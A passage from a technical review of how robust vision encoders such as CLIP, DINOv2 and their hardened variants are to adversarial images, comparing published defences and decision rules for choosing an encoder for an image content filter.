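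FARE's loss gives reason to doubt that the method helps against written words and large masks. It trains the new encoder to match the original CLIP's embedding of every training picture, including pictures with writing in them. If CLIP embeds a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" on it close to photographs of iPods, FARE trains the new encoder to do the same. The method protects against small perturbations around each picture, but beyond those it copies the original encoder's mistakes.

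The AdvXL encoders don't copy CLIP in this way. Malik and colleagues report that their chatbots also resist common corruptions better. The chatbots' low TextVQA scores suggest that these encoders read text less well. That might make written words less effective as an attack, but it would also make the filter worse at noticing abusive captions.

Hardening doesn't seem to help with unusual renderings of objects. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-R is 87.9%. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 85.5% for FARE-2, 80.2% for FARE-4 and 74.3% for TeCoA-4.

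However, a developer could replace the $\ell_\infty$ set in FARE's loss with any $S(x)$ and still need no labels. Alternating between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, as E-AT does, would be an easy extension, and a released FARE encoder would be a sensible starting point because it is already robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. To defend against text added to a picture, training could use the original embedding of the picture without the text as the target. This would teach the encoder to ignore writing, which may be undesirable in a filter.

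### Defences against task-agnostic attacks

Gen-AF and ZePAD deal with a narrower threat, the universal perturbations that an attacker computes on a public encoder without knowing the task. Gen-AF, by Zhou and colleagues, hardens the encoder and the head together for one task, in two stages:

1. Adversarial training updates the encoder with a very low learning rate and the head with a normal one. A penalty keeps clean pictures in the same positions relative to one another, so that the encoder doesn't forget what it learned.
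2. The program ranks the layers by how much they matter for robustness. It freezes the important ones and trains the rest on clean pictures to recover accuracy.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents ZePAD, which uses three encoders. The defender hardens two public encoders that were pretrained with different methods, and trains the third only on local, clean pictures. Each encoder has its own head, and the more confident heads get more weight in the final answer.

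Lei and colleagues compared the methods on STL-10, using a small SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet and a perturbation limit of 10/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last two columns show how much of its clean accuracy each method loses.

| Attack | Gen-AF | ZePAD | Share lost, Gen-AF | Share lost, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 82.1 | – | – |
| UAP | 64.4 | 77.6 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
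| UAPGD | 68.7 | 76.5 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| SSP | 65.9 | 72.9 | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| PAP | 65.5 | 72.1 | 4.7 | 12.1 |
| AdvEncoder | 62.3 | 73.3 | 9.3 | 10.7 |

ZePAD is more accurate than Gen-AF in every row, but only because its clean accuracy is higher. Gen-AF loses a smaller share of its accuracy to four of the five attacks. For the content filter, ZePAD's higher accuracy matters more than Gen-AF's smaller relative losses.

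The "zero-sacrifice" claim depends heavily on the third encoder. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, ZePAD raises average clean accuracy from 65.2% to 94.4% with ImageNet-pretrained encoders. House numbers look little like ImageNet images, and the third encoder was trained on them. On animal photographs, removing that encoder reduced clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the 85.0% achieved without the defense, but reduced robust accuracy only from 74.7% to 72.5%.

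Lei and colleagues also state that Gen-AF lowers clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. But in their results, the undefended classifier reaches only 66.1% with the same encoder and dataset. Gen-AF's 68.7% is higher than that, so its real effect on clean accuracy is unclear.

More usefully, one round of ZePAD hardening can serve several tasks. Hardening on CIFAR-10 raised average accuracy on traffic signs under the AdvEncoder attack from 17.2% to 55.0%, and clean accuracy from 79.2% to 83.3%. Gen-AF would need a new round of training for the traffic signs.

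The three encoders can also be used to flag pictures that may be adversarial, by comparing whether the hardened pair is noticeably more confident than the clean-trained one. This check was right 82.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 63.9% on SVHN. Even 82.5% accuracy is far too low for a large platform. If one upload in a thousand is adversarial and the check errs equally often on adversarial and clean pictures, fewer than one in 200 flagged pictures would be adversarial.

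In these main tests, the attacker knows the public encoder's pretraining method and data but doesn't optimise against the finished three-encoder system. The tests therefore don't show what would happen if the attacker also had the hardened weights.

### Changing the picture instead of the encoder

Sometimes the platform can't retrain the encoder, perhaps because other teams depend on it, but it can still process each picture before encoding it. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) uses Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old technique for showing pictures with few colours. The program visits the pixels in order, rounds each colour value to the nearest of $K$ levels, and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it hasn't visited. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a value of 100 becomes 127.5, and the values of those neighbours drop a little to compensate. Dithering keeps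 the picture's overall colours but disrupts the fine pattern of the perturbation.

They tested this on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S at 3/255. The table gives classification accuracy on Pascal VOC, in percent. The SIA attack optimises the perturbation over randomly resized, rotated and otherwise altered copies of the picture, so that it survives processing.

| Processing | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
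| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| JPEG compression | 94.6 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 |
| Rounding to 3 levels | 85.9 | 80.1 | 65.7 |
| Dithering to 3 levels | 91.7 | 87.8 | 75.2 |
| Dithering to 3 levels, then blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 |
| Diffusion denoising, low noise | 95.5 | 46.3 | 2.2 |
| Diffusion denoising, high noise | 80.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 |

Much of the benefit comes from the blur, which alone keeps 69.7% accuracy under SIA. Dithering the picture before blurring it adds another ten points. Diffusion denoising, a form of purification, uses a generative model to add noise to the picture and then remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. With enough noise, it works about as well as dithering but lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 14 points.

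These attacks did not account for the defence, so Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew of the dithering. This attacker computed the gradient as if rounding left the values unchanged, to get around gradient masking. Accuracy with dithering and blur fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%.

This result is probably much too favourable. In one setting, where the attacker rounds the picture at every step, the attack was very weak, leaving even the undefended model at 91.6%. The result for blur alone is more worrying, because the informed attack reduced it only from 69.7% to 67.4%, although blur is differentiable. An attacker who included blur in the search could compute exact gradients through the blur and the encoder, as in attacks on standard networks, which usually fall to nearly zero. The attack seems to have modelled the rounding but not the blur. A fair test would model both and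 add a search that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack. The diffusion results have the same problem, because the informed attack was designed for rounding rather than denoising.

Malik and colleagues found in 2026 that applying strong random transformations to the image made a standard chatbot about as robust as one with a hardened encoder. Their attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. An attacker who does know can average the gradient over many random transformations, roughly as SIA does.

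Randomised smoothing is the exception, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the right answer has probability $p > 1/2$ under the noise, no $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.64. At 224 × 224 pixels, that guarantees protection against an $\ell_\infty$ attack only up to about 0.4/255, a tenth of the usual budget. The guarantee is no help against warps, because even slight ones can far exceed this $\ell_2$ limit. The encoder must also recognise very noisy pictures, which a standard one may not do without a denoiser in front of it.

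### Combining several encoders

Since each encoder has different weaknesses, a platform might hope to hedge by using several at once. Whether this works depends on how it combines them. The simplest method is to join the embeddings and train one linear head on the result. The lead of the correct class $y$ over class $k$ is then a sum over the encoders,

$$\sum_j (w_y^j - w_k^j)\cdot g_j(x),$$

where $w_y^j$ and $w_k^j$ are the parts of the head's weights that apply to encoder $j$. Suppose a hardened encoder and a standard one each contribute 4 to the lead. An attack might lower the hardened encoder's contribution to 3 and the standard one's to −10, so the answer changes even though the hardened encoder held up. The combination is then about as fragile as its weakest member. Training on clean pictures won't teach the head to avoid this, because the standard encoder is often the more accurate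 one there. Some vision-language models also feed the outputs of several encoders to one language model. The sum doesn't describe a language model exactly, but the same danger exists.

ZePAD's confidence weighting has a similar weakness. A branch whose highest class probability is $m$ gets a weight proportional to $m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$. Suppose the final answer is the weighted average of the branches' probabilities, and an attacker makes the unhardened branch almost certain of a wrong class, which gives that branch a weight of about 4.5. If two hardened branches each give the right class 80%, they have weights of about 2 each and together contribute only 3.1 to the right class, so the ensemble picks the wrong one. Each would need to give the right class about 87% to change the result. In practice the attacker doesn't have the unhardened branch's weights, because the defender trained it privately,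 so part of ZePAD's protection depends on keeping that encoder secret.

The content filter has a better option because its attackers want only one kind of mistake. It can give each encoder its own head and block a picture if any of them flags it. A banned picture then gets through only if a single altered version fools every encoder, so the filter is safe if one encoder flags every version the attacker can make. However, this method also produces more false alarms. If three encoders each wrongly flag 1% of harmless pictures, the filter blocks between 1% and 3% of them.

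This rule helps most when the encoders fail on different changes, such as when a FARE encoder withstands faint noise and a DINOv2 encoder handles masks better. But an uploader can apply both changes to the same picture, using the mask to fool the first encoder and the noise to fool the second. To test the hedge, the platform has to attack all the encoders at once with combined changes, because testing each encoder separately would not reveal this weakness.

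## How adapting an encoder to a task changes its robustness

Attacking a public encoder shows how far its embeddings can move, but not how many of the finished system's answers will change. Suppose a perturbation can move any embedding by up to 0.5. With a linear head, the answer changes only if the embedding crosses the boundary between two classes. Its distance from the boundary between the correct class $y$ and another class $k$ is the difference between their scores divided by $\|w_y - w_k\|_2$, where $w_y$ and $w_k$ are the head's weights for the two classes. If the head separates indoor scenes from outdoor ones, most embeddings might lie 2 or more from the boundary, and the attack would rarely change an answer. If it separates 200 species of bird, many embeddings might lie within 0.5 of a boundary, and the same attack could change many more answers. Full fine-tuning also changes the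 encoder, and therefore how far a perturbation can move its embeddings.

### Weaknesses inherited from pretraining

Classifiers often rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well in ordinary pictures but that a tiny perturbation can alter. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a fine-tuned model inherits these features from the pretrained one. The team trained ResNet-18s on seven datasets in three ways: from random weights, with a new head on a frozen ImageNet encoder, and with full fine-tuning. They attacked the models using projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 0.5, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale, which would make it an eighth of the usual budget. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the datasets. Alphabet is the team's own set of noisy pictures of letters.

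| Dataset | From scratch: clean | Attacked | Frozen encoder: clean | Attacked | Fully fine-tuned: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 | 40.2 | 86.5 | 3.4 | 89.8 | 15.7 |
| Cars | 74.5 | 53.6 | 41.9 | 0.1 | 81.3 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 57.3 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 1.3 |
| Alphabet | 100.0 | 99.9 | 59.6 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 2.9 |

Pretraining followed by full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on Pets by 29 points but made the network much easier to attack. On CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, it barely raised clean accuracy and removed nearly all the robustness. Full fine-tuning still gave higher accuracy under attack than a frozen encoder on all seven datasets.

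To find out where the weakness came from, Zhang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on the finished Alphabet classifier and applied it to versions saved during fine-tuning. It fooled the network almost as often at the very start of fine-tuning, before the network could have learned much from the letters. Universal perturbations computed on the original ImageNet model also fooled the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on networks trained from scratch. Çağatan and colleagues' later results fit the explanation that the weakness comes from pretraining, since their encoders kept nearly the same ranking under universal perturbations after full fine-tuning.

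The evidence for inheritance is stronger than the case for training from scratch. With four times the budget, PGD left the from-scratch network with 5.5% accuracy on Pets and 1.1% on CIFAR-10. On Flowers, the from-scratch network scored 3.5% under "AA" (presumably AutoAttack) and the fine-tuned one scored 11.4%, which contradicts the paper's claim that the fine-tuned model is less robust by every criterion. A content filter trained from scratch would probably lose a lot of clean accuracy and still fail at the usual budget.

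### Robustness rises and then falls during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also introduce new weaknesses. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, attacked a ViT-B repeatedly while they fine-tuned it on clean pictures. On Caltech-256, a set of pictures of everyday objects, accuracy under PGD rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. They suggest that in the early steps the newly added parts mostly learn to use the encoder's existing features, while in later steps the model learns non-robust features of the new dataset.

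Stopping early might therefore preserve some robustness while losing little clean accuracy. But the perturbation budget was only 1/255, and standard models usually have close to zero robust accuracy at 4/255, so there may be little robustness to preserve against larger perturbations.

The study also compared seven ways of fine-tuning, five of which train only a small number of weights. BitFit adjusts the constants that each layer adds to its output, and LoRA adds a compact correction to the attention layers' weights. Adapter and Compacter insert small trainable layers, while (IA)³ rescales the signals between layers. For each method, Li and colleagues kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both clean and robust accuracy. They then measured the area under the curve through those checkpoints. A larger area means a better trade-off between the two accuracies.

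| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds (CUB-200) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

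BitFit looks like the safer default because it is within 0.01 of the best result on all three complex datasets, while LoRA and Adapter do worse than full fine-tuning on Caltech-256. The paper recommends BitFit for simple tasks, but for complex ones it recommends methods that adjust the attention layers.

The paper also argues theoretically that updating more weights makes a classifier more fragile, but the derivation contains an error. In the paper's linear model, full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which can't change any prediction. The formula still gives the fine-tuned classifier a different accuracy, because the derivation treats two copies of the same noise as independent.

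When the team fine-tuned on one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested on others, such as clip art, accuracy on the new styles rose and then levelled off. Full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. Testing on new styles would therefore not have revealed the loss of adversarial robustness.

Fine-tuning on corrupted images can add robustness, but the gain may be limited to the family of corruptions used in training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on blurred or noisy ImageNet images. Training on one family of corruptions improved accuracy on that family but did not affect accuracy on the others. Accuracy on clean images barely changed.

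### Classic adversarial training and TRADES

A platform that wants more robustness than ordinary fine-tuning leaves can use adversarial fine-tuning. It first has to choose a loss. Classic adversarial training, described earlier, uses only the perturbed image $x'$:

$$L_{\text{AT}} = -\log f_y(x'),$$

where $f_y$ is the probability that the model gives the correct class. TRADES, introduced in 2019, uses both versions of the image:

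$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log f_y(x) + \beta \sum_k f_k(x)\,\log\frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x')}.$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model gives the same probabilities for both images and grows as the probabilities differ more. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the perturbed one. The classic loss is $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$. With $\beta = 1$, the TRADES loss is about $0.11 + 0.23 = 0.33$ (after rounding). Classic training pushes the model's prediction on the perturbed image towards the label. TRADES uses the label only for the clean image and trains the model to make the same prediction on the perturbed image, even when that prediction is wrong. TRADES also needs more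 memory, because training must store the computations for both images.

### Forty encoders under the same tests

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares these losses on 40 pretrained encoders with 5 to 90 million weights. Twenty-six had ordinary supervised pretraining, five had adversarial pretraining, and the other nine learned with self-supervision, with CLIP, or with CLIP followed by training on labels. The team adapted each encoder in three ways: full fine-tuning for 50 passes over the data, full fine-tuning for five passes, and linear probing for 50 passes. All three used adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255.

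The six datasets contain everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite pictures, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. The five tests cover clean images, common corruptions, and $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. Combining 40 encoders, two losses, three protocols, six datasets and five tests gives 7,200 measurements.

The study gives each configuration two scores. The sum score is the total of its 30 accuracies (six datasets times five tests), so dividing it by 30 gives the mean accuracy. The Borda score is based on how the configuration ranks against the others for each of the 30 accuracies, with more points for higher ranks.

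The table gives mean accuracy in percent for the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the transformer ViT-B, both trained with TRADES.

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B: full, 50 passes | Full, 5 passes | Linear, 50 passes | ViT-B: full, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k labels | 66.0 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 30.7 |
| CLIP on LAION-2B | 64.7 | 15.4 | 25.1 | 42.8 |
| ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet-1k labels | 56.7 | 15.5 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
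| Adversarial, ImageNet-1k labels | 55.4 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 30.9 |
| ImageNet-1k labels | 54.7 | 21.4 | 18.7 | 41.7 |
| CLIP, then labels | 48.8 | 6.4 | 22.0 | 50.8 |

The ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22k labels ranked first overall, and a convolutional encoder ranked first on each of the six datasets. On the everyday objects and the satellite pictures, the best configuration kept more than 80% accuracy in every test. The paper suggests that TRADES makes convolutional networks less prone to overfitting local patterns.

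The advantage over transformers varies by model. Swin-B and EVA-02, two other transformers, reached 60.2% and 58.7%, far above any ViT-B. CoAtNet-2, which combines convolution and attention, reached 62.9%. The best pretraining also depends on the architecture. Pretraining with ImageNet-22k labels produced the best ConvNeXt-B, but a ViT-B pretrained the same way scored 11 points lower than one pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k.

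After 50 passes, TRADES gave a higher mean accuracy than classic training for 34 of the 40 encoders. With the winning ConvNeXt-B, TRADES reached 66.0% and classic training 53.3%. The paper also reports that hardened encoders do best when fine-tuning uses a different loss from pretraining, as in the best result on five of the six datasets. But all five hardened encoders had classic adversarial pretraining, so using a different loss meant using TRADES, which usually did better anyway.

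Two details of the tests limit how far these scores apply to an unknown threat. One of the five tests uses clean images and another uses the $\ell_\infty$ attack from training, so the mean partly reflects ordinary accuracy and preparation for a known attack. The test program also seems to run only one of AutoAttack's four searches on each image, rotating through them, which would make the models look more robust than a full AutoAttack would.

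The rankings on the five tests were fairly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. Clean accuracy was most closely related to accuracy on common corruptions and least to accuracy under $\ell_1$ attack. Some of the agreement probably comes from configurations that learned too little to do well on any test.

### Little training or a frozen encoder

Adversarial pretraining helped most when adaptation was restricted. Adversarially pretrained encoders ranked first, second and third by Borda score both after five passes and with linear probing. After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth.

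The hardened encoders had only a small lead in mean accuracy. After five passes, a hardened ConvNeXt-T reached 25.8% and the standard Swin-B 24.2%. With linear probing, a hardened DeiT-S, a small transformer, reached 30.4% and the standard EVA-02 27.0%. This comparison may understate how much hardening would help the content filter, because the mean includes accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures. An encoder with 67.5% accuracy on both and zero under all three attacks would also average 27%.

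The Borda score has a different flaw, which is that it can rank a model highly even when its accuracy is no better than chance. In linear probing, EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES ranked tenth out of 80 with a mean accuracy of 1.8%, the same as guessing would average on these datasets. A network that always predicts the same class keeps that accuracy under attack, so it can outrank encoders whose accuracy drops to zero.

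The five-pass runs also involved very little training. Each weight update used a batch of 1,042 images, more than the whole Flowers training set, so five passes gave roughly five updates on that dataset. Of the 80 configurations, 22 averaged less than 3.4%. The study therefore supports starting from a hardened encoder when training is very short, but it doesn't show how much training a standard encoder needs to catch up. Hardening doesn't guarantee a good result, since the hardened ConvNeXt-B averaged only about 11% under both restricted protocols.

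### Whether cheap runs predict expensive ones

A platform with many candidate encoders would like to test them briefly and fully fine-tune only a few. For the 40 encoders trained with TRADES, the rank correlation with 50 passes of full fine-tuning, based on published sum scores, is about 0.77 for linear probing and about 0.52 for five-pass runs. Seven of the ten best linear probes by sum score were among the eight best configurations after full fine-tuning, including the winner, compared with only four of the ten best five-pass runs.

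The choice of score matters a lot here. Of the ten configurations with the best Borda scores under linear probing, only one was among the ten best after full fine-tuning, and another finished last.

Adversarial linear probing also saves less computation than the paper's term "low-cost proxy" suggests. It trains few weights, but each of the ten attack steps still runs the whole encoder forwards and backwards, so 50 passes take nearly as much computation as 50 passes of full fine-tuning. Five passes take about a tenth as much, but predict the result less well.

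These findings from *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, come from small models and small training sets. DINOv2-G has about twelve times as many weights as the largest encoders in the study, and a platform might have millions of labelled pictures instead of a few thousand. Each configuration had 140 minutes for tuning, so larger models had fewer attempts. The study did not include patches, masks or optimised warps. A platform could reuse the study's method, but would need to repeat the comparison with its own pictures and a wider range of attacks.

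Which network is most robust may depend on the dataset used for fine-tuning. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned three small networks and found ResNet-50 the most robust on CIFAR-10 and MobileNet the most robust on handwritten digits. The evidence is weak because the attacks seem to have failed in some cases. On the digits, PGD never lowered MobileNet's accuracy below 69.6%, but a single-step attack, which should be weaker, lowered it to 10.2%.

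### Segmentation and depth estimation

A shared encoder may serve tasks that need a prediction for every pixel, such as segmentation and depth estimation. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested DINO and DINOv2 encoders on these two tasks and on classification, with a linear head for each task. They attacked either the embedding or the system's final output, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

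They also hardened a DINO ViT-B with DeACL, a method that uses no labels. If $g_0$ is the original encoder, $g$ the new one and $d$ a distance based on cosine similarity, DeACL minimises

$$d\big(g(x), g_0(x)\big) + \gamma\, d\big(g(x'), g(x)\big).$$

The first term keeps clean embeddings near the original ones, and the second keeps each perturbed embedding near its clean version. Kowalczuk and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2 and trained on ImageNet. The table shows the results before and after hardening. Classification is measured by accuracy and segmentation by mean overlap, both in percent. Depth is measured by error, so lower is better.

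| Task and dataset | Clean | Embedding attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 94 → 91 | 1 → 73 | 0 → 2 |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | 76 → 72 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 3 |
| Classification, STL-10 | 98 → 97 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 23 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | 27 → 24 | 1 → 14 | 1 → 1 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 45 → 36 | 6 → 31 | 6 → 3 |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 56 → 51 | 6 → 30 | 0 → 2 |
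| Depth, NYU-Depth v2 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

Hardening reduced clean performance on every task. Classification scores fell by at most about 5%, while segmentation scores fell by 9% to 20%. Researchers had tested DeACL mainly on classification, which would have hidden much of this loss.

By Pulfer and colleagues' measure of relative efficiency, the embedding attack on CIFAR-10 was 99% as effective as the output attack before hardening, but only 20% as effective afterwards. The embedding attack tries to move the embedding as far as possible in any direction, and DeACL reduces how far it can move. An attacker who knows the head only needs to move the embedding a short distance, across the boundary between two classes. A platform that tested a hardened encoder only through its embeddings could therefore greatly overestimate the robustness of the finished filter.

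However, the test attacked DeACL at 8/255, twice the budget used in its training. FARE also hardens an encoder without labels, and its CLIP encoder still classified about a third of ImageNet images correctly under output attacks at 4/255. The DeACL results are therefore not evidence that label-free hardening must fail. DeACL kept 23% accuracy under the output attack on STL-10, whose pictures come from ImageNet, so robustness may also depend on how well the hardening images match the task.

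Better performance on clean images didn't bring greater robustness. In depth estimation, the standard DINOv2 ViT-B had a lower error than the original DINO on clean images (0.46 vs. 0.61) but a higher error under the output attack (2.74 vs. 1.79).

Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest training against several kinds of perturbation and hardening the encoder separately for each intended task. Separate hardening would lose much of the convenience of a shared encoder. Lei and colleagues have since developed ZePAD, which aims to harden an encoder once for use across tasks. They tested it only on classification, so their work does not show whether one round of hardening can protect segmentation or depth estimation from an attacker who knows the task head.

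## Choosing an encoder when the threat is unknown

After testing several encoders against several attacks, the platform will probably find that none is best against all of them. It then needs a rule for choosing one, and the right rule depends on what the platform assumes about the uploaders.

### Four decision rules

Let $a_{fj}$ be the accuracy of the filter with encoder $f$ under attack $j$, and let there be $m$ attacks. Four common rules are:

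$$\text{best mean:}\quad \max_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_j a_{fj} \qquad\qquad \text{best worst attack:}\quad \max_f \min_j a_{fj}$$

$$\text{least maximum regret:}\quad \min_f \max_j \big(\max_g a_{gj} - a_{fj}\big) \qquad\qquad \text{best expected accuracy:}\quad \max_f \sum_j \pi_j a_{fj}$$

Choosing the encoder with the best mean score across the listed attacks makes sense when attackers choose their attacks independently of which encoder the platform uses. This is roughly true of uploaders who copy old tricks from a forum. The rule also assumes that attackers use every attack on the list equally often.

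An adaptive opponent tries several attacks and keeps whichever works best, so the platform should pick the encoder whose accuracy under its own most damaging attack is highest. If the opponent can also switch attacks from image to image, the platform should compare union accuracy instead.

Regret is the accuracy the platform loses by not having picked the best encoder for the attack that actually came. Minimising the maximum regret suits a platform that can't tell what kind of opponent it has and wants to avoid a badly wrong choice. Dai and colleagues' competitiveness ratio is a relative version of the same idea.

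Choosing by expected accuracy requires a probability $\pi_j$ for each attack. This is the natural rule for a platform with good records of past attacks. Rough guesses can also be useful, because the platform can calculate how wrong they would have to be to change its choice of encoder.

Dai and colleagues also describe a stricter approach, which sets a minimum performance for each attack. A platform could require at least 10% accuracy under every attack and then apply one of the four rules to the remaining encoders.

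### DINOv2 against a hardened transformer

Two models from ImageNet-UA show how much the rule matters: the standard DINOv2 ViT-L, with 86.1% accuracy on clean images, and the ViT-B hardened against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255, with 76.8%. The table applies the rules to the accuracies under each attack, which Kaufmann and colleagues measured and an earlier section lists. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

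| Rule | DINOv2 ViT-L | Hardened ViT-B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the eight core attacks | 27.7 | 25.8 | DINOv2 |
| Mean with $\ell_\infty$ as a ninth attack | 26.3 | 29.3 | ViT-B |
| Worst attack | 14.2 (Snow) | 8.1 (Kaleidoscope) | DINOv2 |
| Maximum regret, eight attacks | 38.3 (JPEG) | 38.1 (Kaleidoscope) | nearly equal |
| Maximum regret, nine attacks | 41.8 ($\ell_\infty$) | 38.1 (Kaleidoscope) | ViT-B |
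| Lowest share of the better model's accuracy | 27 ($\ell_\infty$) | 18 (Kaleidoscope) | DINOv2 |

When the encoder is chosen by mean accuracy, adding a single $\ell_\infty$ attack to the evaluation reverses the choice. Adding it is reasonable because $\ell_\infty$ attacks are widely known and easy to run, and an unknown threat may be a familiar attack. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that defenders should expect a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

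The mean over the same eight attacks depends on how the platform groups them. Four of the attacks (Wood, Kaleidoscope, Snow and Gabor) lay something over the picture, so overlays make up half of the score when every attack has equal weight. The platform could instead treat these four as one family, Glitch and Pixel as another, and JPEG and Elastic as one family each. Averaging within each family and then across the four families gives DINOv2 a score of 26.7 and the ViT-B 29.3. This grouping is as defensible as equal weights, but it puts the ViT-B ahead instead of DINOv2.

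The near tie in maximum regret is also fragile, because regret depends on which other encoders are on the list. If the platform added a third encoder with 50% accuracy under Kaleidoscope, the ViT-B's maximum regret would rise to 41.9 and DINOv2 would win, even if the third encoder was useless against every other attack. Many decision theorists consider this a serious flaw in the rule. A platform that uses it should at least leave out candidates it would never deploy.

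These figures aren't enough to compare the two models' union accuracy. It is at most 14.2% for DINOv2 and 8.1% for the ViT-B, but it could be close to zero for either model.

The comparison is also little help in judging whether hardening is worthwhile in general, because DINOv2 ViT-L has about three and a half times as many weights as the ViT-B and its pretraining differed. A hardened encoder as large as the ViT-L might win under more of the rules. A platform choosing between only these two models doesn't need to know what causes the difference, but the larger model's extra computation might matter.

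### How likely the ℓ∞ attack has to be

Suppose attackers alter every picture. They use $\ell_\infty$ perturbations with probability $p$ and otherwise pick one of the eight core attacks with equal probability. The hardened model then has the higher expected accuracy when

$$57.1p + 25.8(1-p) > 15.3p + 27.7(1-p),$$

which happens when $p$ is above about 4%. That is a low bar, because the hardened model gains 41.8 points under $\ell_\infty$ and loses only 1.9 on average under the rest.

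In practice most pictures arrive unaltered, and DINOv2 is 9.3 points more accurate on those. If $q$ is the share of pictures that attackers alter, the two models break even when

$$9.3(1-q) = q\,\big[41.8p - 1.9(1-p)\big].$$

| Share of pictures attacked | Share of attacks that must be $\ell_\infty$ for the hardened model to win |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 18% | 100% |

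If attackers alter fewer than about 18% of pictures, DINOv2 is more accurate overall even when every attack is an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

For the content filter, however, overall accuracy is a poor measure of success. Attackers alter a tiny share of all uploads but perhaps a large share of the banned ones, and letting a banned picture through probably does more harm than blocking a harmless one. If an error on an attacked picture is 10 times as harmful as an error on a clean one, and all attacks are $\ell_\infty$, the break-even share falls from 18% to 2.2%. If it is 100 times as harmful, the share falls to 0.2%. The platform may find it easier to agree on this ratio than on the probability of an attack.

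### If DINOv2's scores are too high

Earlier results suggest that the attack behind DINOv2's $\ell_\infty$ score of 15.3% missed perturbations that would have fooled the model, since two stronger attacks reduced the score to zero. If we use zero instead, the hardened model does better when every picture is attacked and more than 3% of the attacks are $\ell_\infty$. When all attacks are $\ell_\infty$, the break-even share of attacked pictures falls to 14%. That share would be slightly higher if the stronger attacks also lowered the ViT-B's score.

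The other eight scores may have the same problem. DINOv2 leads by 1.9 points in the eight-attack mean, and that lead would disappear if a better search lowered its mean by two points more than the ViT-B's. In the pessimistic case described earlier, about 14 points of each DINOv2 score come from failed searches. If the ViT-B's scores stayed the same, the ViT-B would have the higher mean (25.8 to 13.5), the higher worst-attack score (8.1 to 0) and the lower maximum regret (24 to 52).

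The choice between these two models therefore depends more on the quality of the attacks than on the decision rule. The platform should rerun the eight attacks on DINOv2 with a stronger search before debating which rule to use.

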